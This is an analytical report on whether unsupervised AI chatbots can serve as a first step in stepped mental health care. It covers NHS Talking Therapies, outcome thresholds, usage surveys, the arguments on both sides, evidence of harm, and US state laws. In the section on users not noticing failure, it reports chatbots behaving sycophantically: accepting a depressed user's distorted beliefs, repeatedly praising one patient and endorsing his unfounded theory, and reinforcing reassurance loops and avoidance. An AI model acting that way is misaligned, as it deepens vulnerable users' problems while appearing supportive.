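# Where unsupervised AI support fits in stepped mental health care

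## Stepped care, its measures and the kinds of AI support

In stepped care, most people start with the lightest treatment likely to help them. The service then checks whether the treatment is working and moves those who do not improve to something more intensive. Health systems use stepped care mainly for depression and anxiety disorders, which are common and respond to psychological therapy, but most countries have too few therapists trained to treat them. A full course of therapy generally takes 12 to 20 sessions with a therapist, while supported self-help may take only an hour or two of someone's time per patient. If enough people recover with the lighter treatment, therapists have time for those who do not.

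Many people now also discuss their mental health with AI chatbots, which are available at any hour and often free. Most of this is unsupervised AI support, meaning that no human routinely reads the conversations or reviews the person's progress. It uses even less professional time than supported self-help, so it looks like a natural bottom step. Whether it can serve as one depends on what a step has to do, which is easiest to see in a working system.

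### The steps in England

NHS Talking Therapies treats adults with depression and anxiety disorders across England. It began in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies. In 2022–23 it saw 1.24 million people, of whom about 664,000 went on to have a course of treatment. NHS England sets out its rules in the *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018). This report uses the March 2024 revision.

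Step 1 is primary care, where a GP may recognise the problem and refer the patient, though people can also refer themselves. Step 2 is low-intensity treatment, which is brief and structured and takes little practitioner time per patient. Psychological wellbeing practitioners deliver it, using a limited set of techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that they learn on an accredited course. CBT is a family of therapies that work on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Much of the practitioners' work is helping patients use self-help material, in print or online, and some also run groups. At step 3, a therapist accredited in a particular therapy gives high-intensity treatment, usually one-to-one and weekly. For depression, this may be CBT, counselling, interpersonal psychotherapy or one of several other therapies. For most anxiety disorders, it is a version of CBT specific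 to the disorder. NHS England suggests that high-intensity therapists should make up about 65% of the clinical workforce and wellbeing practitioners 35%, even in services where many people start at step 2.

A trained clinician should assess every patient before treatment starts. Together they identify the main problem and which step suits it. The default is the least intrusive treatment with evidence for that problem, though some problems have no evidence-based low-intensity treatment. People with post-traumatic stress disorder or social anxiety disorder should go straight to step 3, and NHS England generally wants the same for people with more severe depression.

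NHS England lists stepping patients up without first trying step 2 as a sign of a poorly performing service. But it also tells services not to put patients through step 2 when they clearly need step 3, because doing so uses more therapist time overall. These two pieces of advice are compatible only if the assessor can tell which patients clearly need step 3, and much of the dispute over matching people to a level of care is about how well anyone can do this.

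Once treatment begins, the patient should get an adequate dose of it, and services should not cap the number of sessions arbitrarily. At scheduled reviews, clinicians look at the patient's scores and can consult a supervisor. They step the patient up if there is no improvement, down if a lighter treatment would now be enough, and out if another kind of help, or none, would now be better.

### Why the checking matters

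*Delivering stepped care*, an analysis of how services put the model into practice, describes a stepped system as self-correcting because most patients start on low-intensity treatment and those who do not benefit move to more intensive treatment. The case for starting low depends on that correction. Without monitoring, or without a higher step to move to, patients stay on low-intensity treatment even when it does not help them. These patients may end up worse off than before if they conclude from one failed attempt that treatment does not work for them.

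When a patient stops attending, the service has a duty to find out why. In a stepped system, the clinician should treat the absence as possible evidence that the treatment was wrong, rather than assume poor motivation. NHS England accordingly expects services to try hard to contact patients who drop out of contact during treatment. It also reports that services which step up more of the patients who have not recovered at step 2 have higher overall recovery rates. This is the pattern we would expect if stepped care corrects itself, but it comes from a comparison between services, and well-run services probably do many other things well that could also raise their recovery rates.

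Services also have to measure outcomes for people who leave treatment early. Before England's NHS Talking Therapies programme, most therapy services collected scores only at the beginning and end of treatment. Many patients left before anyone took the second score, and they had tended to do less well, so services overestimated their own success. NHS Talking Therapies now measures symptoms at every session, so it nearly always has a last score even for patients who leave early. It has outcome data for 98.5% of the people who have a course of treatment. A company that surveys only the users who stay with its chatbot is likely to overestimate its success for the same reason the earlier services did.

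### Scores and thresholds

Most of this measurement relies on two short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression, and the GAD-7 has seven about anxiety. Patients rate each item from 0 to 3, so the maximum scores are 27 and 21. NHS England uses two thresholds for each questionnaire.

| Questionnaire | Range | Caseness | Reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 0–27 | 10 or more | 6 points or more |
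| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 0–21 | 8 or more | 4 points or more |

Caseness means a score high enough to count as a clinical case on that measure. It is not a diagnosis, since someone can score above 10 on the PHQ-9 because of an anxiety disorder or some other problem. Reliable change is a change larger than measurement error would explain. People's answers vary a little from week to week even when their condition has not changed, so a service needs to know how large a fall it can ignore. The usual threshold is 1.96 × s × √(2(1 − r)), where s is the standard deviation of patients' scores and r is the questionnaire's reliability, with 1 as perfect. For illustration, if s is 6 and r is 0.87, the threshold is 6 points. A patient whose condition had not changed would show a larger difference only about one time in twenty.

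From these thresholds NHS England builds its outcome categories, and each one takes both questionnaires into account:

- A patient has recovered if at least one score was at caseness at the start and both are below it at the end.
- Reliable improvement means that at least one score has fallen by the reliable amount and neither has risen by it.
- Reliable recovery requires both of these together.
- Reliable deterioration is the mirror image of reliable improvement: at least one reliable rise and no reliable fall.

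Suppose a patient starts guided self-help with a PHQ-9 score of 17 and finishes with 12, while their GAD-7 score stays at 6, below caseness. The starting PHQ-9 score is close to the 2022–23 average of 17.2 for patients whose main problem was depression. It is also near the border between less and more severe depression, so another assessor might have offered high-intensity treatment from the start.

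The patient's PHQ-9 score has fallen by 5 points to 12. This is not reliable improvement, which requires a fall of at least 6 points, or recovery, because 12 is still above the cut-off of 10. The patient may well feel better, and may actually be better, but a fall of this size is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the answers. With a final score of 11, the patient would count as reliably improved but still a case, and with a score of 9, as reliably recovered.

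A patient can also recover without reliable improvement. Someone whose PHQ-9 score goes from 11 to 9 has recovered on a change of two points, which is why recovery alone is a weak standard. If the first patient's GAD-7 score had dropped from 13 to 9 while the PHQ-9 went from 17 to 12, the four-point fall in anxiety would have been enough for reliable improvement, even with both scores still at caseness.

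The next step depends on when the patient scores 12. Halfway through guided self-help, it is a matter for the scheduled review. The score is improving, so the practitioner and supervisor may reasonably continue if they expect further gains, or they may reconsider whether they have identified the right problem. At the end of the course, there is much less room for judgement. NHS England wants people who are still at caseness after low-intensity treatment to receive at least one full dose of high-intensity treatment within the same episode of care. The patient should therefore not be discharged because of a five-point improvement, or sent back to the GP for a new referral.

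If the same person uses a chatbot at home, their score may fall from 17 to 12 without anyone measuring it. They feel somewhat better and use the chatbot less, but no review is due and no service is obliged to offer them a place at step 3. The care in the two cases would be quite different even if the treatment effect were identical.

The two questionnaires can miss some problems. People with social anxiety disorder often avoid the situations they fear, and a sizeable proportion of those disabled by the condition score below the GAD-7 threshold for caseness. For such disorders, NHS England has services add a questionnaire specific to the disorder and use it instead of the GAD-7 to calculate recovery. It also has them track how far the problem interferes with work, home and social life, since disability can persist after symptoms improve. The PHQ-9 includes a question about thoughts of self-harm,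 but standard risk questions predict very poorly when clinicians rely on them alone.

### Guided, unguided and unsupervised

Digital self-help existed well before AI chatbots. Most of it is iCBT, cognitive behavioural therapy that people work through over the internet in a series of lessons and exercises. Researchers divide these programmes into guided and unguided. *Diminishing Effects After Recurrent Use of Self-Guided Internet-Based Interventions in Depression* defines a guided programme as one in which a therapist or other trained person supports the user, for example by email or telephone. In an unguided, or self-guided, programme, the user gets no additional human support. Automated reminders do not count as guidance. The guide does not have to be a clinician. *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes* is a meta-analysis (a pooling of many trials) of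 guidance by people without clinical qualifications.

Guidance takes much less time than therapy, but it does take some. According to NICE's *Nine treatment options to be made available for adults with depression*, digital therapies for depression need an average of 90 minutes with a therapist, against 8 hours in standard care. For anxiety the figures are 4 hours and 10. (NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, issues the treatment guidance that the English service follows.)

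The terms "unguided" and "unsupervised" are often confused. A programme is unguided when nobody helps the person work through it, and support is unsupervised when nobody monitors how the person is doing. At step 2, NHS England lists unguided self-help for generalised anxiety disorder and panic disorder, but self-help for depression has to be guided. A patient with panic disorder might therefore work through a self-help course alone, but a clinician has assessed them and sees the questionnaires they fill in, and they can still move to step 3. Someone who downloads the same course from an app store has no assessment, monitoring or route to step 3.

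The line between guided and unguided support is also unclear in trials, because taking part often involves human contact. *Human contact in internet-based interventions for depression*, another meta-analysis, separates out the programmes in which participants had no contact with anyone before or during the programme. A participant who has a diagnostic interview with a researcher and then works through the lessons alone counts as unguided. But that situation is quite different from a stranger opening an app, and results from one do not necessarily apply to the other.

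The older terms also fit chatbots poorly, but for a different reason. A good chatbot can encourage the user, clear up a misunderstanding about an exercise and ask how last week's plan went, as a human guide would. Under the trials' definition, the programme is still unguided because no person is helping. In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) argue that the field needs new categories for such systems and propose a five-stage taxonomy. They reject the popular comparison with levels of self-driving in cars because the two domains differ too much in their demands and end goals, and they introduce the term "agentic guidance capability". Whether software can replace what a guide contributes is an empirical question that new terminology cannot settle.

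### Kinds of AI support

Not all the AI systems that people turn to for mental health support were built for it. *From promise to practice*, a discussion of AI in mental health care in the Middle East and North Africa, criticizes how often people treat systems with very different purposes as interchangeable. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT handle almost any topic, and many users talk to them in ways that resemble therapy. These models may draw on a great deal of clinical knowledge, but that does not guarantee safe or consistent answers to a person in distress.

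Purpose-built therapy chatbots have narrower clinical goals, such as taking a user through CBT exercises. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* explains that older therapy chatbots reply from scripts according to fixed rules, while newer ones generate their replies with a large language model. This difference matters when reading trials. Designers can read every line of a script before release, which they cannot do with generated replies, but generated replies can respond to what the user has actually written. Several therapy chatbots of both types are open to the public without a referral, so "purpose-built" does not imply that a clinician is involved.

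*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* further divides consumer chatbots into three types. Assistants help with everyday tasks, companions offer personal conversation with a single chatbot that adapts to its user over time, and character platforms let users create chatbots and publish them for others. Companions fit awkwardly into stepped care because a treatment step has a limited length, after which somebody checks whether it worked, and a companion's maker has little reason to build in such an ending.

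Other AI tools work inside a service. Some help clinicians. *The Digital Mirror* defines AI decision support as systems that support clinical judgement without replacing it, for instance by flagging possible problems or drafting summaries. Others gather information from patients before a clinician assesses them. NICE permits two of these "digital front door" tools in NHS Talking Therapies for three years, during which the companies must collect evidence. *NHS to use AI-supported digital tools for accessing therapy services* (Wilkinson, 2025), which reported on the draft guidance, names them as Limbic Access and the Wysa Digital Referral Assistant.

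A product's role in care matters more than its brand. Wysa's referral assistant, for example, may collect information for an assessment, but NICE found too little evidence to recommend Wysa for early NHS use as a treatment for adults with depression, and restricted that use to formal research with ethical approval. Whether a chatbot is supervised depends on how it is used, not on the software. A service could offer a therapy chatbot after an assessment and review the patient's scores every fortnight, while someone else uses the same chatbot without any monitoring.

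### Letting people choose their step

Some stepped systems don't leave the starting point mainly to an assessor. One is Stepped Care 2.0, which the Canadian not-for-profit consultancy Stepped Care Solutions adapted from the British model and which several Canadian provinces and territories have adopted. *Implementing One-at-a-Time Therapy in community addiction and mental health centres* describes nine steps, from educational material that people use by themselves to crisis care and comprehensive case management. Treatment can begin at any step, depending on what the person needs, prefers and feels ready for, and not on the severity of symptoms alone. Someone with marked depression who does not want weekly therapy can start with something less intensive, and nobody has to try a lower step without success before getting a higher one.

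The other large difference is speed. The model offers same-day access, often through "one-at-a-time" therapy, in which the clinician treats each session as complete in itself and works on whatever most concerns the person at the time. *Provider perceptions of the anticipated benefits, barriers, and facilitators* (2023), a study of the model's introduction in New Brunswick, cites falls in waiting times of 68% in Newfoundland and Labrador and 79% in the Northwest Territories after services there adopted the model. Shorter waits are worth having but do not show that more people got better, and the study rates the risk of bias in these findings as high. It calls the evidence for the model as a whole "promising at best".

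Stepped Care 2.0, a Canadian model, is a partial precedent for unsupervised AI. It relaxes the rule about where people start, and a person who opens a chatbot has also chosen a step. But *Implementation-effectiveness of the power over pain portal* describes patients choosing resources together with their healthcare provider at the Ottawa Hospital Pain Clinic, which adopted the framework when waits had reached almost six months. The model also keeps stepped care's self-correction, with continuous monitoring of outcomes and a change of plan if the results are poor.

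Opinions divide on how much of that apparatus AI support can do without. Some would make it a first step available to anyone without assessment or referral, because the realistic alternative for many people is no help at all. Others accept it only alongside human care, with a person who guides the work or at least follows progress. A third group would offer it only within stratified care, in which a service first assesses each person and sets the intensity of their initial treatment accordingly. They worry that people who need a therapist from the start would otherwise lose time at a step unlikely to help them. These groups disagree about facts as much as values: how much human guidance adds to digital self-help, what AI support achieves without it, whether such support speeds up or delays access to treatment, and whether the decision to step up can be turned into rules that an AI could follow.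 Most of the outcome data on these questions come from adults with depression and anxiety, above all in England, so we can infer little from them about teenagers or people with conditions such as psychosis or eating disorders.

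## The case for AI as an open first step

The case for letting anyone use AI support without assessment or supervision starts with the people who get no treatment. In the United States, 18% of adolescents aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in a single year, and 40% of those received no mental health care (McBain, Stein and colleagues, 2025). Adults often cannot find a therapist with room for them. In a 2025 survey by the American Psychological Association, nearly half of psychologists had no openings for new patients and more than a third accepted no health insurance (Valley News, 2026). The shortage is far worse in poorer countries. Low-income regions have an average of one mental health professional per 100,000 people, compared with 60 in high-income countries, according to *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026).

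Training enough therapists to close gaps of this size would take many years, while a chatbot can serve another user today at very little cost. Advocates of open access conclude that people should be able to use one without waiting for a clinician to assess them.

### Who makes the case

Much of the argument comes from Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, and Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, who began building the therapy chatbot Therabot at Dartmouth College in 2019. Heinz told Valley News that there is "a huge gap between people who need treatment and the availability for it". Jacobson estimates in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the US has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. He would like AI to help the many people without in-person care, though he does not think it can replace that care.

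Neither of them wants AI to treat people unsupervised, at least for now. Heinz says in the same article that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Therabot is still available only in research studies, and a human monitored every interaction in its first randomised trial, as Fortune (2025) reported. But they do want less oversight than that. In Pushkin's podcast episode *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), Jacobson hoped for "decreasing levels of oversight" in everyday use, with some oversight remaining and the software flagging messages that a human should see. In 2026 he testified against a New Hampshire bill with stricter review requirements. Citizens Count's *Should NH restrict the use of AI in mental health practice?* quotes his objection that the requirements "turn scalable care back into unscalable care". The Dartmouth researchers therefore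 provide most of the premises for an open first step but do not endorse one.

They also have a commercial interest. According to Dartmouth's *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026), Jacobson has worked to license the technology and secure funding for Therabot Labs, LLC, a company he founded with Heinz.

Companies that sell directly to the public go further in practice. Slingshot AI's venture-funded chatbot Ash offers "24/7 emotional support" and is billed as "the first AI designed for therapy" (ClearHealthCosts, 2026). Talkspace markets its chatbot Tee as "a private place to talk about anything, at any time" (*Talkspace Launch AI Chatbot*). Both companies gain from more users, whether or not those users get better.

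Some of the strongest statements of this case come from opponents of regulation. Free the People, a campaign group, argues in *Why We Should Let AI Compete in Mental Health Care* that states are restricting therapy chatbots while more than 122 million Americans live over 30 miles from treatment. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that the ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. In *Lawmakers want to stop ChatGPT from checking that mole*, a critic of a New York bill calls it "cruel" to keep even reassurance from people who cannot get or afford care.

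British officials also stress access but attach conditions. On 23 November 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and NICE launched a programme to work out how to evaluate and regulate AI for mental health. In MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), the agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, says AI could "transform access to mental health support". The health innovation minister, James Frith, adds that innovation "must go hand in hand with safety and public confidence". Neither proposes that people start with a chatbot before anyone has assessed them.

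### How many people already use AI this way

In its announcement, the MHRA said that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, citing only "recent research". The figure and wording match Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, for which the polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the UK between 27 October and 3 November 2025. The 37% combines regular and occasional users, and "wellbeing" is broad enough that someone who once asked ChatGPT how to relax before an exam could reasonably have answered yes.

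Other surveys asked narrower or different questions. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, asked adults whether they had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of people aged 12 to 21 about advice they sought when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) combined emotional support with companionship and social interaction. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* reported that result as though all of it were therapy.

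| Survey | When | Who | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Health UK | Oct–Nov 2025 | 2,000 people in the UK, 16+ | To support mental health or wellbeing | 37% |
| AISI | Published Dec 2025 | 2,028 people in the UK | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction | 33% |
| RAND | Nov 2025 | 1,009 people in the US, 12–21 | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |

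KFF's 16% is probably the safest figure for adults, because KFF recruited its sample at random and asked about a fixed period. Even that comes to tens of millions of Americans. RAND's figure for young people rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year, bringing the number of young users to about 8.2 million (Click2Houston, 2026). Regular use is much rarer. In the AISI survey, nearly 10% used AI for these purposes weekly and 4% daily.

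Many people do not want mental health support from AI, so it could not be the only first step. *Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?* (Gifford, 2026) describes a YouGov survey in which 59% of UK adults said they would never talk to a chatbot about their mental health.

### What people would have had otherwise

Advocates think it unfair to compare a chatbot with a therapist the user would never have seen. When the podcast's host suggested to Jacobson that a bot only has to be better than nothing, he agreed, but he also planned a trial comparing a bot with human therapists.

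A chatbot appeals to people with no other help partly because it is available when clinics are closed. Therabot's users often wrote to it in the middle of the night, and Jacobson thinks they were also comfortable with it because it would not judge them. Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions, who gave similar reasons and liked disclosing things at their own pace. Mental Health UK found that more men (42%) than women (33%) had used chatbots for their mental health, and suggests that AI may reach people who have traditionally been slower to seek help. Cost also matters. In KFF's survey, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults.

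Constant availability may also be a drawback. Dominic Candido, a psychologist in private practice, told Valley News that he takes calls between sessions only for emergencies, because patients who can always reach him may come to depend on that access.

The comparison with nothing also does not fit most users. The charity Mind surveyed people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports that 60% had used them instead of formal support such as a GP or talking therapy. Of that 60%, only 18% (about 11% of all the users) said that they could not get formal support, while 31% preferred AI. Some of those who preferred AI might well have gone without help if chatbots did not exist, and for them the comparison would still be right. But they apparently had other options, so an advocate needs evidence that they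 would not have used those options.

For many people, the alternative to a therapy chatbot is now a general-purpose one. In the Mental Health UK survey, 66% of those who had used chatbots had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and 29% had used products made for mental health. An Ash user in Illinois, writing for Cities 92.9, complained that the state's law would block the safer tools and leave the risky ones alone. This is a good argument against banning only the purpose-built products. It also means a company like Slingshot AI should have to show that its chatbot is better than ChatGPT, which is a harder test than being better than nothing.

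### Multiplying reach by effect

As a graduate student, Jacobson released an app called Mood Triggers, which tracked people's moods and habits. About 50,000 people installed it in one year, and he concluded that he had reached more people than he could have treated in a career as a psychologist. Installing an app doesn't mean that someone got better, but his comparison explains why advocates would accept a weak treatment if it reaches enough people.

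The argument can be put as a calculation. Researchers often report a standardised effect, the difference between the average outcomes of people with and without a treatment, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI support reaches a million people with an effect of 0.2, and therapy reaches 100,000 people with an effect of 0.6.

- AI support: 1,000,000 × 0.2 = 200,000
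- Therapy: 100,000 × 0.6 = 60,000

AI support produces more than three times as much total benefit as therapy, although each user gains only a third as much as each therapy patient. It would match therapy's total with an effect of 0.06. But this calculation assumes that the average effect across all million users is 0.2. If that figure comes from a trial in which people kept using the chatbot, and most of the public give up after two days, the estimated total will be much too high.

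Adding effects across people also treats many small gains as equal to a few large ones. With a standard deviation of 6 points on the PHQ-9, an effect size of 0.2 is an average gain of 1.2 points. That average could mean that everyone gains 1.2 points, which is too little to detect in any one person, or that one user in five gains 6 points, enough to count as reliable improvement, while the others gain nothing. The total is the same, but the second result would be far easier to defend as treatment. Anyone who thinks that severely depressed people have a stronger claim to help will not judge either result by the total alone.

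The net gain is 200,000 only if AI support diverts nobody from better care. In the extreme case, all 100,000 therapy patients are among the million and give up therapy for the chatbot. Each of them loses 0.4, yet the total still rises from 60,000 to 200,000. By this arithmetic, closing therapy services could count as progress. Hardly any advocate wants that, so advocates need a reason other than the total to protect people who do better with a therapist.

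An average can also hide people whom the treatment harms. If 900,000 users gain 0.3 and the other 100,000 get worse by 0.7, the average is still a gain of 0.2. The Mental Health UK survey gives some reason to worry about this. Of those who had used chatbots for their mental health, 66% found them beneficial, but 11% said that chatbots had made them more anxious or depressed, and 9% said that chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. That 9% is fewer than 70 people, and their answers cannot establish causation. Neither can those of the 20% who said that a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, so advocates who cite this survey for its benefits should take its harms just as seriously.

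### A first step or a bridge

There are two proposals for AI support. One is to offer it as a first step for people who want nothing more, such as those in the Mind survey who preferred it to formal support. The other is to offer it as interim help for people already waiting for treatment. In the Mental Health UK survey, 24% of chatbot users gave long waits as a reason for using one.

The treatment gap mainly supports the first proposal, since many of the people in it are not on any waiting list. The proposal would fail if trials found that people using AI support without staff did no better than people left to themselves, or if many users would otherwise have sought treatment and done better. KFF found that 42% of those who had used AI for mental health followed up with a mental health professional, but we don't know how many would have done so without it. Harm to an identifiable group would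 also be a serious problem, because a service open to everyone doesn't assess people first and so couldn't turn that group away. The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed considered AI useful for mild to moderate distress but inadequate for trauma or crises. They had learned this partly from their own experience of therapy, which many people at a first step would not have.

A chatbot used as a bridge to treatment can be useful even if symptom scores barely change, provided it makes a six-month wait more bearable and people still turn up for treatment. Evidence that users leave the waiting list while still unwell, start treatment later, or benefit less from it would undermine the case for this use. Even a modest improvement could lead people to give up their place because they feel well enough, though they still score above the threshold for caseness. To detect these effects, researchers would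 have to compare people on the same waiting list with and without the chatbot, and follow them beyond the start of treatment.

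## The case for keeping a human in every step

People who want a human in every step still accept some uses of AI, such as a chatbot that takes someone through exercises between appointments. The charity Rethink Mental Illness states in *Digital mental health technology* that digital tools should never replace safe human support.

The Centre for Mental Health, a British charity, takes this view in *Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, a November 2026 briefing by Leia Clifton. Clifton finds an established evidence base for digital and AI tools that support human contact without replacing it, and that people use after a clinician or support worker has identified what they need. She warns against drifting into a "digital by default" system and calls for urgent research on smartphone apps and general-purpose chatbots.

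The briefing draws on evidence from members of a group called Head On and aims to influence the government's mental health strategy, so it is not a neutral survey of the field. Good evidence for a tool used with a practitioner doesn't show that the tool fails without one. Nobody has yet established that it works alone, which is reason enough for a health service not to prescribe it, but a weaker reason to stop people using an app they have chosen themselves.

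### Why users may not notice that it is failing

A service can start people on a low-intensity treatment because someone outside the treatment notices when it fails. If a chatbot is the whole step, only the user can notice, and some chatbot faults make that harder.

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a depressed person writes that their friends only invite them out of pity. A CBT practitioner would treat this as a belief to test, perhaps by asking what happened the last time they went. A chatbot may sympathise with how painful it is to be pitied, and so accept the belief as fact. Therapists sometimes deliberately depart from a patient's view so that the patient can see it as one view among several. *The Digital Mirror* calls these departures "calibrated mismatches". A user who meets only agreement will probably feel understood, and has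 little reason to suspect that the treatment isn't working.

Reassurance can do harm even when it is accurate. Someone who fears that their palpitations mean a heart attack asks if they are dangerous and is relieved to learn that they probably are not. The relief makes them more likely to ask again, and they never find out that the fear would have passed without an answer. A friend eventually tires of the question, but a chatbot will keep answering it at any hour. Lily Shervington, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, told Mind that chatbots also feed the cycle by asking questions in return, which traps people in further loops of thought. Avoiding a feared situation keeps anxiety going in the same way, and therapists quoted in *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), report AI tools reinforcing avoidance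 in under-18s.

In *Unequal benefits, unequal harms*, a discussion paper for the Centre for Mental Health, the patient advocate David Gilbert (2026) describes how his reliance on ChatGPT developed. He had bad withdrawal symptoms after cutting his dose of an anti-anxiety medicine and asked ChatGPT about them. It gave him useful information, with academic references and a plan for reducing the dose. Over the next few weeks he went back more and more often for reassurance, and it kept telling him how courageous he was. Then it supported his theory that eye movements were the root cause of his anxiety, which no doctor or therapist had taken seriously. Gilbert grew uneasy and sent the exchange to his human therapist, who told him to stop at once.

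This is only one case, and Gilbert still uses ChatGPT to reflect on his day. But the correction came from someone outside the conversation, and most people who use a chatbot alone have no one to send it to.

Gilbert came to see his use as close to dependence. Therapists encourage patients to rely on them less as they get better at managing by themselves, but a chatbot does this only if its designers build it in. Someone who still uses a chatbot every day after six months may be benefiting or may be unable to stop, and the company's usage figures look the same in both cases. A practitioner who saw that the person's PHQ-9 scores hadn't changed in those six months would at least know to ask whether the chatbot was helping.

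The chatbot may also treat the wrong problem. A person with post-traumatic stress disorder might ask only for help with sleep and spend months on sleep exercises, though NHS England would send them straight to step 3. *The Digital Mirror* describes a comparison in which ChatGPT-4 was good at structuring psychiatric cases and suggesting possible diagnoses, but did worse than physicians at in-depth interviewing and risk assessment. Current models are several generations newer and may well interview better, but an app opened for help with sleep still has to be designed to look for other problems.

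### How common the harm is

All of this is plausible, but we also need to know how often it happens. For *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) searched five databases in September 2025 and followed up references in November, and found 3,293 records including duplicates. Three of them screened the records and kept 119 papers that focused on harm to mental health from chatbots based on large language models. The team included preprints, left out papers mainly about benefits, and did not grade the quality of the studies.

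| Topic | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Argument without new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of chatbots' replies to set prompts |
| Overreliance in thinking and study | 15 | Correlations, interviews and three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 correlational studies at a single point in time |
| Delusions ("AI psychosis") | 7 | Six conceptual papers and one test of replies |

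The general papers name 22 types of harm. Some are psychiatric, such as worsening suicidal thoughts, while others concern relationships, thinking skills or privacy. The papers also name faults in the replies, including false information, bias and sycophancy.

In tests, chatbots both overestimated and underestimated the severity of cases compared with professionals, though they usually gave adequate safety information when a prompt mentioned suicide. In one test with simulated users, chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at than ones stated openly. These tests didn't involve real users, who may ignore a bad answer. The only survey among the 29 papers on mental health support suggests that regular users rarely encounter harmful content.

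The research on dependence has a different problem, since distress may lead to heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. One study followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In an experiment with 981 people, the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use chatbots more had worse outcomes. These findings weaken the claim that chatbots cause the distress. They also suggest that many of the heaviest users need more help than a chatbot can give, and without a review nobody will offer them that extra help.

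Diel and colleagues say they don't know how often these harms occur or how badly they affect users, and they warn that their review should not be read as weighing risks against benefits. Their search ended in November 2025, so the models in these papers are at least a year old. Torous writes in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* that researchers have neither a list of the harms that AI causes nor methods to measure them. Neither supporters of human oversight nor supporters of open access can therefore claim to know how common serious harm is. Routine review would produce some of the missing data, which is a modest argument for such review.

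Many clinicians already think that harm from AI support is common. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. They had seen a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of their patients using AI for support. Most (76%) said that this use was harming clients' wellbeing, while 88% were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight and 80% about clients relying on AI too much.

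The survey had 197 answers, so the 76% would have a margin of error of about six points even if the BPS had drawn its sample at random. The larger problem is that practitioners don't see people who never book an appointment, either because a chatbot helped them enough or because it persuaded them that they don't need one. We therefore cannot use the survey to estimate what share of users come to harm, or how many stay away from therapy. It is better evidence that chatbots now come up regularly in therapists' work, and therapists are well placed to recognise reassurance-seeking when a client describes it.

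A bigger survey has the same problem. The American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 licensed psychologists to take part in April 2026 and received 1,242 responses, under 6%. PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* points out that the results capture only psychologists' views of their current patients. Therapists, like companies that sell chatbots, also have a professional interest in the answer.

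### States that have put it into law

Several US states have legislated without waiting for better data. Illinois passed the best-known law in August 2025. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that AI in Illinois may not hold a therapy conversation with a client, make therapeutic decisions on its own, read a client's emotions, or draft a treatment plan without a licensed professional's approval. Therapists may still use it for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent to record or transcribe a session. The law exempts peer support, pastoral counselling and apps sold purely as self-help. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

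The bill's sponsor, State Representative Bob Morgan, explained his aim in Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025): "if you're an AI bot pretending to be a therapist, that is inappropriate". MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025) quotes a state press release that presents the law as a way to protect patients and also the jobs of behavioural health providers. Protecting jobs would justify a ban even if chatbots worked as well as therapists, so it does not support the clinical case.

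Nevada acted two months before Illinois, and five more states followed in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

| State | Became law | What it bans |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 5 June 2025 | Offering chatbots built to deliver mental health care, or claiming that a chatbot can |
| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | AI therapy conversations and independent therapeutic decisions |
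| Tennessee | 1 April 2026 | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | 13 April 2026 | AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | 3 June 2026 | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by licensed therapists |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | AI that delivers mental health services independently |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts, and independent AI decisions or treatment plans |

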